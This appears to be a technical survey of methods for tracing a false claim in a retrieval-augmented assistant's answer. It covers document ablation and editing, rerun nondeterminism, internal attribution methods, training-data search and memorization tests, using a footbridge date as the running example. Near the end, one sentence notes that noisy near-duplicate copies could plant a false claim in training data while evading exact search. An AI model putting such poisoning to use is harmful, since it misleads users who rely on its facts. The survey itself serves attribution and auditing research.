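The investigator should therefore find all the copies before removing anything. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model write out the fact, then check other passages for the same fact with the same value. Covering every passage the model found closed 78% of the gap between covering one copy and covering all of them. Covering every passage that contained the same number or phrase also removed the answer, but hid three times as much of the page. For the footbridge, a search for "1931" would also find census figures and the date work began.

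Removing both pages shows that the claim depends on a date they share. Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of removals can show which copy of the date the model used.

### Switching retrieval off

A closed-book run removes all the documents at once. If the model still answers 1931, its parametric memory can produce the claim without them. If it answers 1934, the documents probably made the difference. A refusal is harder to interpret, because Joren and colleagues found that models declined more often when they had no documents. The model may have stored 1931 but decline to answer without a source. It therefore helps to count refusals separately, or to supply the words "The footbridge opened in" and read the probability of each year.

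Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RePCS*, turn this comparison into a single number, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's token probabilities with and without retrieval:

Z = KL(P with documents ‖ P without documents)

A low Z means the documents hardly changed the answer, so RePCS labels the answer as memorized. Le and colleagues ran 500 questions that the model should not be able to answer from memory and set the cutoff so that 5% of them scored below it.

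RePCS had an AUC of 0.918 and added 4.7% to the time per answer. But at a cutoff that caught 95% of the "memorized" cases, it wrongly flagged 35.8% of the others. The test was also narrow, with 10,000 questions about wireless networks and three old models (CodeGen, Toolformer and InstructGPT). Le and colleagues labeled a question as memorized if its answer was in a fixed database and as clean if it required fresh network measurements, so the labels don't show whether the models had learned the answers.

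Even a perfect version of this test could miss retrieval when either the document or the model's memory would be enough to produce the claim. If the blog and the model's memory both contain the date 1931, Z is low even when the model took the date from the blog.

Bouke applied the same with-and-without comparison to single sentences, to see whether it could find unsupported ones. The score is the average log probability of the sentence's tokens with the full context, minus the average without any. A small gap is suspicious, because the sentence would have been about as likely without the documents. These are the AUCs, with a 14-billion-parameter model doing the scoring:

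| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap and other signals, combined by a trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |

The LLM judge, which simply read the documents, did better on all three, but the gap needs less computation. With a scoring model of only 1.5 billion parameters, it reached 0.717 on RAGTruth using about 1/47 of the judge's computation. Scoring each sentence separately worked better than giving every sentence the score of its whole answer, by 0.033 to 0.071.

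Bouke also removed one chunk of the context at a time and noted which removal hurt each sentence most. Three people checked the chosen chunk for each of 120 supported sentences. It fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%.

None of the scoring models had written the answers, so the method can be used on a commercial assistant whose probabilities are hidden. But it measures how much the scoring model depends on a page, and the assistant may have used the page differently. Results were weak on RAGBench, which consists of short factual answers, probably because the scoring models could already predict the answers without the document. A question like the footbridge's opening date is closer to RAGBench than to the summaries on which the method works best.

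### Changing the date instead of deleting it

Deleting a document removes a claim, but it also shortens the context and moves the later text, as Bouke notes, and either change could affect the answer. Deleting a single sentence can change the meaning of its neighbors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

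Editing a document instead of deleting it avoids most of these problems. The investigator changes 1931 to 1937 in the blog, leaves everything else as it was and asks again. If the answer becomes 1937, the model is taking the year from the blog, because almost nothing else would produce that answer. Deletion gives weaker evidence. The model might stop answering 1931 only because it has become less likely to give any year or to identify the subject correctly.

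A followed edit doesn't rule out memory as a second source, though. Current models usually follow a document that contradicts what they know, as Jeripity Venkata's experiments showed, so the model might answer 1937 with the edited blog and still answer 1931 with no blog at all. Doing both tests separates the cases:

| Delete the blog | Change its date to 1937 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
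| 1931 disappears | Answer becomes 1937 | The date came from the blog |
| 1931 remains | Answer becomes 1937 | The model follows the blog, but memory or another page would also have supplied 1931 |
| 1931 remains | Answer stays 1931 | The date came from memory or another page |
| 1931 disappears | Answer stays 1931 | The blog affects the answer in some other way, perhaps by helping the model recall the bridge |

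Editing a page can also settle whether the assistant misread it. For example, the investigator can change 1931 to 1929 in the sentence "Work began in 1931, and the bridge opened in 1934." If the assistant then says that the bridge opened in 1929, it has confused the start of work with the opening.

If two pages contain the same error, the investigator can put 1937 in the blog and 1938 on the travel site, ask the question, then swap the years and ask again. This shows which page the model follows when they disagree, but not which one it used when they agreed.

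The new date should be believable, since a model may reject a claim that a bridge opened in 2090. It should also fit the rest of the page, so if the blog mentions a ninetieth anniversary in 2021, that has to change as well.

### What spoils a re-run

All of these tests assume that only the documents changed between runs. Often something else has changed too.

The most obvious problem is random sampling. If the original context produces 1931 a quarter of the time, a single re-run will give another answer three times out of four, even if removing the document had no effect.

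Setting the temperature to zero stops the random draw but does not make the output fully repeatable. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the same request can be placed in different batches. Fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only the sampling.

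Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect by running the same prompts 50 times on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, but around 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and it grew with batch size.

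Because of how a model converts raw scores into probabilities, a small change δ in a token's raw score changes its probability p by roughly p(1 − p)δ. That is 0.25δ when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01δ when p is 0.99. A date is therefore especially likely to change between runs when the model splits its probability almost evenly between two years, as may often happen with false claims.

These small differences can change answers. When Yuan and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol without controlling the temperature, it switched between right and wrong on 3% of identical inputs in one set of questions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy at temperature zero changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs of the same test. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes serving software that makes outputs exactly repeatable but runs more slowly. Only whoever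 runs the model can install it.

Replaying a saved context without the blog avoids two problems with searching again. Pages and rankings change over time, so a new search may return different results. Even on the same day, if the assistant is told to exclude the blog's website, the search engine may replace the blog with another page, which could contain the same error.

The provider may also have updated the model. If the provider offers dated versions, the investigator should request the one that gave the original answer, although updates to hardware drivers and software libraries can still alter the results. As a precaution, the investigator can alternate runs of the original context with runs of the one with documents removed. If the original context no longer produces 1931, something other than the documents has changed, and the removal test can't explain the original answer.

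### How many repeats

The number of repeats depends on how much the removal changes the claim's frequency. Let p₁ be the share of answers with the claim before the removal and p₂ the share after it. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed with each version of the context is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If removing a document reduces a claim from 25% of answers to 5%, detecting the change takes 47 runs with the document and 47 without. A fall from 25% to 15% takes about 250 of each. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

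Large changes take far fewer runs to detect. The formula is unreliable for very small samples, but ten runs before the removal and ten after are usually enough to detect a fall from 80% to 10%. If 1931 appears in eight of the first ten answers and one of the second ten, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

Even if a claim appears in none of the reruns, the assistant may still make it some of the time without the removed documents. After ten runs without the claim, its true frequency could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30, the limit is about 10%.

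Testing many documents raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten irrelevant documents and a 5% risk for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to matter. The investigator can use a stricter standard, such as 0.5% per document, or repeat the test on any document that stands out.

An investigator who can read the model's probabilities avoids sampling error and has only numerical variation to deal with. A few runs of the unaltered context show roughly how large it is. Fu and colleagues give the standard error of a standard deviation σ estimated from N runs as about σ/√(2(N − 1)), which is 35% of σ for five runs and 10% for 50. A fall from 0.80 to 0.10 is so much larger than the variation they measured that five runs should be enough. For a fall from 0.80 to 0.77, even 50 runs might leave some doubt.

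## Signals inside the model

Removal tests can't show which source the assistant used if the hobbyist's blog and the model's memory both contain 1931. An investigator who has the model's weights can instead feed the saved context and answer back through the model and record its internal calculations as it predicts "1931".

### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The text passes through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest Llama 2 model), and each layer adds something to the hidden state. Two kinds of component do the adding:

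- An attention head brings in information from other positions. It gives each earlier token a weight, and tokens with high weights contribute most. As the model is about to write the year, a head might carry over "1931" from the blog.
- A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, so it can't read the blog directly. Earlier research suggests that these layers hold much of what a model learned in training.

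The model turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can do the same with a hidden state from an earlier layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. They call this the logit lens.

ReDeEP, the best-known method of this kind, starts from the idea that attention heads handle documents and feed-forward layers handle memory. Experiments described below suggest that this idea is too simple.

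### ReDeEP's two scores

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) computes two scores for every token in an answer to detect whether the answer conflicts with the retrieved text or has no support in it.

The first measures use of the retrieved text. It relies on "copying heads", whose weights tend to pass on the token they read without changing it much. For each of these heads, ReDeEP takes the 10% of context tokens with the highest weights and averages their final hidden states. It then compares this average, e, with the hidden state x of the token in the answer:

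E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when e and x point in the same direction. A high E means the answer resembles the text the head drew on.

The second score measures use of parametric memory. ReDeEP applies the logit lens just before and just after a feed-forward layer, and takes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

P = JSD(before, after)

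A high P means that the layer changed the prediction a lot. The final score is a weighted difference, averaged over the answer:

H = α × (sum of P over selected layers) − β × (sum of E over selected heads)

A high H marks the answer as a likely hallucination. A second version of ReDeEP compares chunks of text instead of single tokens.

To justify the design, Sun and colleagues studied answers from Llama 2 7B in RAGTruth, where people had marked the unsupported parts. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the average E was higher for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers had a higher P for hallucinated answers. The researchers then replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes reduced the likelihood of truthful answers much more than the same changes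 to neighboring heads and layers did.

The researchers also checked whether the attention heads had missed the relevant passage when the model made an error. GPT-4o, used as the judge, found that they hadn't in 77.5% of cases. The model had usually given the right passage the most weight and then lost the information in later steps.

This table gives ReDeEP's AUCs on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a smaller set with accurate documents. The rival in each case is the best of the other methods.

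| Model | RAGTruth, tokens | RAGTruth, chunks | RAGTruth, best rival | Dolly, tokens | Dolly, chunks | Dolly, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

ReDeEP's lead on RAGTruth is small, and the method needed separate tuning for each model and dataset. The chunk version used nine heads and three layers for Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, but one head and one layer for Llama 3 8B on Dolly.

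The bigger problem for tracing is that ReDeEP assumes the retrieved text is correct. If the model copies 1931 from the hobbyist's blog, E is high and P is probably low, so the false date gets a good score. The same could happen if the model takes 1931 from the sentence about when work began, because the year is on the page. An investigator would have to look at E and P separately instead of at H. That might well be informative, but Sun and colleagues tested only whether the scores detect hallucinations, not whether they identify where a claim came from.

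### Seven sources instead of two

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, argue that looking only at documents and memory leaves out much of the model. Each new token also depends on the user's question, the words already in the answer, and LayerNorm, a step that rescales the hidden state. They add that the type of word matters, since a large contribution from feed-forward layers is normal for "the" but suspicious for a name.

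Next token probability attribution (TPA) divides the probability of each token into seven parts. It applies the logit lens before and after every component and attributes the resulting change in probability to that component. The reading after one component is also the reading before the next, so the changes add up exactly to the final probability. TPA then divides the attention part among the heads according to how much each raised the token's score. It divides each head's share among four kinds of text according to the head's attention weights.

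Here is an invented example for "1931", with a final probability of 0.80:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Retrieved text | 0.45 |
| Feed-forward layers | 0.15 |
| Final LayerNorm | 0.10 |
| User's question | 0.05 |
| Earlier words of the answer | 0.03 |
| Current token (the one just before the year) | 0.02 |
| Initial embedding (the current token's starting numbers) | 0.00 |

Finally, TPA averages each of the seven numbers separately for each of 18 parts of speech, such as nouns and numerals. It passes the resulting 126 averages to a classifier trained on answers labeled by people.

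On RAGTruth, TPA's AUCs were 0.787 for Llama 2 7B, 0.868 for Llama 2 13B and 0.821 for Llama 3 8B, all higher than ReDeEP's. On Mistral 7B, which Sun and colleagues did not test, its AUC was 0.910. Some of the advantage may come from the trained classifier rather than the finer split. But when Lu and colleagues left out LayerNorm, F1 (a score that counts both missed errors and false alarms) fell by 5.83% on Llama 3 8B. This supports their claim that two sources are not enough, at least for detecting errors.

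The comparison on Dolly seems to contain a mistake. The AUCs that Lu and colleagues list for ReDeEP are almost identical to the correlation coefficients in ReDeEP's own results, which are a different measure:

| Model | ReDeEP's AUC according to Lu and colleagues | ReDeEP's correlation according to Sun and colleagues | ReDeEP's AUC according to Sun and colleagues | TPA's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
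| Llama 2 7B | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.795 | 0.713 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.584 | 0.590 | 0.842 | 0.816 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.735 | 0.761 |

With the original AUCs, ReDeEP does better than TPA on both Llama 2 models and worse on Llama 3. Dolly has only 100 answers, so each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05, and even the largest gap could be due to chance.

The signals also differ between models. A large LayerNorm contribution to numerals is a sign of hallucination in Llama 2 7B but of a correct answer in Llama 2 13B. An investigator who applied a rule learned on the 7B model to the 13B model could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the year 1931.

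Lu and colleagues tested whether TPA's seven numbers help to detect errors, but not whether they correctly trace an error to its source. The numbers could also point to the wrong source. For example, heads in earlier layers may move the date from the blog into the hidden state at the word "opened" in the answer. If a head in a later layer then reads the date from that position, TPA attributes it to the earlier words of the answer instead of the blog.

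### Interventions inside the model

Causal mediation analysis gives stronger evidence because it changes the model's internal states and measures what happens to the answer. One common version has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original input and save its hidden states.
2. Run it again on a damaged input, for example with random noise added to the name in the question.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but restore one saved state. See how much of the answer's original probability comes back.

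The recovery in the third step is the "indirect effect" of the restored state. If this effect is large, the state carried information the answer needed.

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, applied this to Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). They asked simple factual questions, with and without a short passage that GPT-4 wrote to contain the answer exactly once. In 50 traced examples, the indirect effect of Llama 2's feed-forward layers at the end of the subject's name fell from 0.2 without the passage to 0.0375 with it. The researchers concluded that the models take a "shortcut" and use little of their stored knowledge when they have a passage.

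Part of this fall may come from the method. In the runs with a passage, the researchers damaged the whole passage as well as the name, so restoring a single state repaired a smaller share of the damage. In a second test, which avoids this problem, they blocked the attention heads from passing information from one chosen word to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Blocking the subject in the question lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%. Blocking the answer's words in the passage lowered it by 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2.

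Blocking attention to the blog's date would test the effect of removing the date while leaving the page's text in place, but it would have the same weakness when more than one source could have produced the claim on its own.

Farahani and Johansson tested Atlas with passages that contradicted the model's memory. They kept only questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without the passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with a false one, such as Rome for the capital of Iran. They found that Atlas mostly copied the false answer, and that the states at the answer's words had by far the largest effect. Adding noise to other words suggested that Atlas first determines whether a passage is relevant, using the subject and the relation (here, "capital of"), and only then copies from it.

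Their examples show how crude this judgment can be. Asked for the capital of Sweden, Atlas answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95 after reading that Milan became Sweden's official capital in 1634. It gave "Milan" a probability of 0.98 after reading only that Milan "became well-known in Sweden since 1634", with no mention of a capital. After reading that Milan became the capital of Italy, Atlas went back to Stockholm. The Wexmoor assistant might similarly take 1931 from the sentence about building work because that sentence mentions the right bridge.

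These two studies are compatible with ReDeEP, which links errors to too much use of memory, because a model can rely mostly on documents in general and still rely more on memory than usual when it makes an error. Wadhwa and colleagues and Farahani and Johansson measured what models usually do with a short, clear passage that contains an answer. In ReDeEP, Sun and colleagues compared good and bad answers to longer tasks, such as summaries. Differences between the models may also affect the results. Atlas was trained together with its search system, and Farahani and Johansson say it is unclear whether ordinary language models behave the same way.

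Studies disagree about what feed-forward layers do. ReDeEP treats a large change in these layers as a sign of memory, but in Atlas, the middle feed-forward layers helped pass on words the model was copying from the document. When Li and colleagues removed the most relevant sentence, their divergence measure also showed a response in the middle and later feed-forward layers. A high P could therefore mean that the model is processing the blog's date rather than recalling one from memory.

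### Known and unknown names

If a model invents a claim, it helps to find out whether it had learned anything about the subject. In the 2024 paper *Do I Know This Entity?*, Javier Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of this in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many separate features, each ideally with a single meaning. Some features were active for athletes, films, cities and songs that the model could recall facts about, and others for names it couldn't. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the model refuse more questions, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent answers about unfamiliar names.

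*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features makes the model decline to answer by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known" features that suppress this default. The made-up name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known" features artificially, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

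The mechanism can also fail without any interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. This probably happened because the model recognized his name, which suppressed the refusal, but could not recall any of his papers.

Something similar could happen with the footbridge. The model might have been trained on pages about Wexmoor's market, and this could be enough to suppress a refusal even if its training data never included the bridge's opening date. It would then produce a plausible year. Finding such a misfire would explain why the model answered at all, but not why it gave 1931. The same features would be active if it had learned that date from an old guidebook.

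### Probes that predict the source

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's hidden states. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer trained probes to predict whether an answer came from the context or from memory.

They needed training examples in which they knew where the model's answer came from, so they tested whether a model could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, which forced the model to answer from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. This produced roughly 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

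A probe that used only the final layer had an F1 score of about 0.84 (1 is perfect) at the first token of the answer. The best probe, which combined all the layers, scored 0.92 to 0.93 at that token and 0.95 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the passage scored 0.65 to 0.68, so some of the answers, but not most, could be predicted from the wording. The probes also reached 92% to 99% accuracy on two other sets of questions.

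However, a simple text search could also sort most of the training examples, because the name was in the passage only when the answer came from the context rather than from memory. The probe may therefore have learned to detect whether the name had already appeared, and a name's presence in the passage doesn't show that the model took it from there.

The investigator most needs a probe when the blog and the model's memory both contain 1931. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) used a benchmark with known sources to test methods for tracing answers to the context. When the context and the model's knowledge overlapped, as they do here, every method was close to chance at separating the two. Consistent rankings of the sources were not necessarily correct. Probes might do better, but their high scores so far come from cases with only one possible source.

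Even an accurate probe would not show whether the model used the wrong source, since the right source depends on the instructions. In an example from Jeripity Venkata, a document names David Nutter as a film's director, while the model has learned that it was Gus Trikonis. The correct answer is Nutter if the user asks for an answer based on the document, and Trikonis if the user asks for the model's own knowledge.

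All of these methods require the weights of the model that gave the answer, so Bouke's approach of substituting an open model won't work here. ReDeEP, TPA and the source probes also have results only for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which answered directly, whereas many current assistants write out long reasoning first. If 1931 appears in the reasoning, the final answer may copy it from there, so the investigator should measure where the year first appears.

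## Searching the training text and testing for memorization

If the earlier tests suggest that 1931 came from parametric memory, the investigator still has to find the training text that the date came from. Anyone can search the training text of an open model such as OLMo 2, but with a closed model, an outsider can usually only start from a suspect passage and test whether the model was trained on it.

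### Searching everything the model read

The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, offers a tool that compares an answer with the model's whole training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works for OLMo 2 32B, whose training text contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool goes through five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
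2. Keep the most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure this, the tool multiplies together how frequent each token is in the training text. Long stretches and rare words give low products.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch, picking at random if there are more.
4. Merge stretches that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by the words they share with the question and answer, giving more weight to rarer words.

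This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length because the developers sorted the training text in advance. Their index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find the longest match for "opened in 1931 by the mayor", the software looks up where that phrase would fall in the list and compares it with the entries just before and after, one of which must share the most opening words with it.

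The user sees the matching stretches highlighted, with the documents beside them. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words in OLMo's training documents. For most pretraining documents, the tool also gives the address of the original web page, so the user can check how reliable the source is.

The footbridge answer would be harder to trace because it is so short. The tool might match "opened in 1931" in "The footbridge opened in 1931" to pages about cinemas and schools. A guidebook that reads "Wexmoor gained its footbridge in 1931" makes the same claim but shares no long stretch of text with the answer. Searching the index for "Wexmoor" and reading every result would work better, though this is practical only for a subject like a small town, not for one with a million pages.

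*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows how much small changes can hinder the search for a source. The researchers renamed some of the variables in pieces of code and looked for the originals. For pieces longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how near the top of the results the true source appeared. Each new name broke a long match into short ones, which many other documents also contained. OLMoTrace did better than the rival on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. If a model rewords a false claim from its training text, the source would probably be harder to find for the same reason.

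Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that users should not treat the documents as causes of the answer or evidence for it. A training document that gives 1931 is only a possible source of the date, and there may be several. If a thorough search finds none, the model may have made up the date or learned it from a page that the search terms missed.

### Common Crawl as a stand-in

Most companies don't publish their training text, so the usual substitute is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by a nonprofit. Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* (2024) calls it the main training dataset of the original ChatGPT.

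The archive differs from the text used to train any one model. Mozilla points out that the archive covers neither the whole web nor a representative sample. Its maintainers deliberately keep material such as hate speech, which researchers may want to study but developers may want to filter out. Developers also add text from other sources, such as books.

If Common Crawl's archive has an old guidebook page with the date 1931, saved before the model's training ended, the model could have been trained on it. The archive can't show whether the developer kept the page in the training data. If the page isn't in the archive, the training data could still have included the guidebook as part of a collection of scanned books.

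### Asking the model to continue a passage

An investigator who has the guidebook can test whether the model memorized it by giving the model the opening of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. Researchers call this extraction. Carlini and colleagues used it on language models in 2021, and in 2023 Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from an early version of ChatGPT. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), the standard test gives the model the first 50 of 100 tokens of known training text and requires it to produce the other 50 exactly.

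In most such tests, the model always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt produces only one continuation. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can miss memorized text. In one example, Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation. The correct next token was only the second most likely, so the model picked a wrong one and did not return to the original text. With ordinary random sampling, it produced all 50 tokens 16.2% of the time.

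Let p be the probability that one sample reproduces the passage. A sample fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success in n samples) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per sample, p | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 16.2% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
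| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The formula also gives the number of samples needed for a given chance of success. A 95% chance requires log(0.05)/log(1 − p) samples, which is 17 when p is 16.2% and 2,995 when p is 0.1%.

An investigator who can see the model's probabilities can calculate p without sampling by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. If the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Even a p of 0.1% for 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

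### How long a match has to be

The sentence about the footbridge is much too short for this test. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) gives the accepted minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper criticizes a study that reported that commercial models had memorized nearly all of some books, based on matches of only five words. A model can write "two cups on the table" without having read it in any particular book. Cooper also argues that the study's prompts may have given away some of the wording, but accepts that its matches of hundreds of words are genuine.

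Whether a match is long enough depends on how often the model would produce it without having read the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this with OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training text and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. The model received 50 tokens of each and had to continue exactly:

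| Length of continuation | Passages in the training text | Newer passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% correct | 1.84% correct |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% correct | 0.04% correct |

With 10 tokens, the model was only about four times as likely to continue a passage from its training text as one from outside it, but with 50 tokens it was at least 18 times as likely. The true ratio is probably higher, because the 0.04% rate for passages thought to be outside the training text came from one passage that turned out to be in it.

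Failing a memorization test is almost no evidence that a model wasn't trained on a passage. OLMo 2 failed the 50-token test on more than 99% of the passages known to be in its training data.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test for a single passage. The investigator collects N control passages that the model can't have read and computes the same score, such as p, for all of them. The result is:

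p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

For the guidebook, the controls could be 99 passages from local guidebooks published after the model's training ended. If none of them scores as high as the suspect passage, the p-value is 1/100. This means the test would wrongly flag a passage of this kind that was not in the training text at most 1% of the time.

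The controls have to resemble the suspect passage in style, format and length. The model also can't have been trained on them, which is hard to ensure because new writing can quote older work. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel that the researchers used as a control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was already in the model's training data.

Controls also show when the prompt, rather than memorization, accounts for the output. When the researchers prompted a version of OLMo 2 to repeat a text, it repeated old and new texts equally well. With a specially tuned prompt, they got Llama 2 13B to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. So if an investigator pastes the guidebook's sentence about 1931 into the prompt and the model outputs 1931, that isn't evidence that the model memorized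 the sentence.

### How much models have memorized

Models memorize some documents almost completely and most others hardly at all. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book a few characters at a time and computed p for every 50-token stretch.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Stretches with a p of at least 1% covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book, and the researchers could recover almost the whole book from its first few words. Such stretches covered 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. The model had memorized about 0.6% of the stretches in a random sample from the collection that contained these books.

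An average like this is weak evidence about any particular document. A well-known text that appears on thousands of websites might be easy to extract. A guidebook to Wexmoor is probably closer to *Sandman Slim*, so the test will probably fail even if the model was trained on the guidebook.

Sampling also finds much less memorized text than calculating probabilities does. In their 2026 experiments, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities for *The Da Vinci Code* with those for a newer book by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the older book, but only 12.3% was in stretches that 100,000 samples would have a 95% chance of reproducing exactly. For a stretch with a p of 10⁻²¹, the formula gives about 3 × 10²¹ samples, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand samples per second.

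Commercial models have memorized long texts too. *Extracting books from production language models* reports recovering whole books almost word for word from one of them. But Cooper notes that training a model to behave as an assistant makes it less likely to continue a passage in the standard test, so a commercial assistant that doesn't continue the guidebook may still have been trained on it.

### Which copy the model read

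Even a successful extraction doesn't show which document the text came from. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, and found that it could still continue four passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, and the training data very likely included them from other sources. Similarly, the paragraph in the Wexmoor guidebook could come from an older leaflet that several websites have copied.

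Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested the effect of removing known copies of a passage from the training text. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete, including about 152,000 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training text and trained the models again from scratch.

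The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers looked up some of these and found near-duplicates of each in the training text, which had not been deleted because they differed slightly. When the researchers also deleted any text that shared five tokens in a row with a passage, the models could complete only about 1% of the passages. Many of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Many of the passages this model could complete were software licenses and other boilerplate.

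Researchers disagree about what this means. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues conclude that a model can complete a text that was not in its training data, at least under the usual definitions. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that training on a near-duplicate should count as training on the text, so the experiment does not show that extraction is unreliable. For tracing, the definition hardly matters, because the model could learn the same wrong date from a slightly altered copy of the guidebook, which a search for the exact paragraph would not find.

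Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models on many copies of a text, each with about half of its tokens replaced at random. The models learned to complete the original, although no copy contained more than scattered fragments of it. Someone could use similar copies to plant a false claim and hide it from an exact search.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a way of guessing whether a text was in the training data without requiring the model to reproduce it. The simplest version takes the average log probability of the text's tokens:

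score = (1/T) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(t_T | all earlier tokens)]

T is the number of tokens. A high score means the model finds the text unsurprising, perhaps because it has read it before.

A high score on a memorization test may only mean that the text is predictable. "The town has a market on Saturdays" would get a high score from any good model, whether or not the model had been trained on that sentence. A document that appeared once in the training data, among billions of others, may leave little trace. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) cites experiments in which models could reproduce a passage only after training on it repeatedly.

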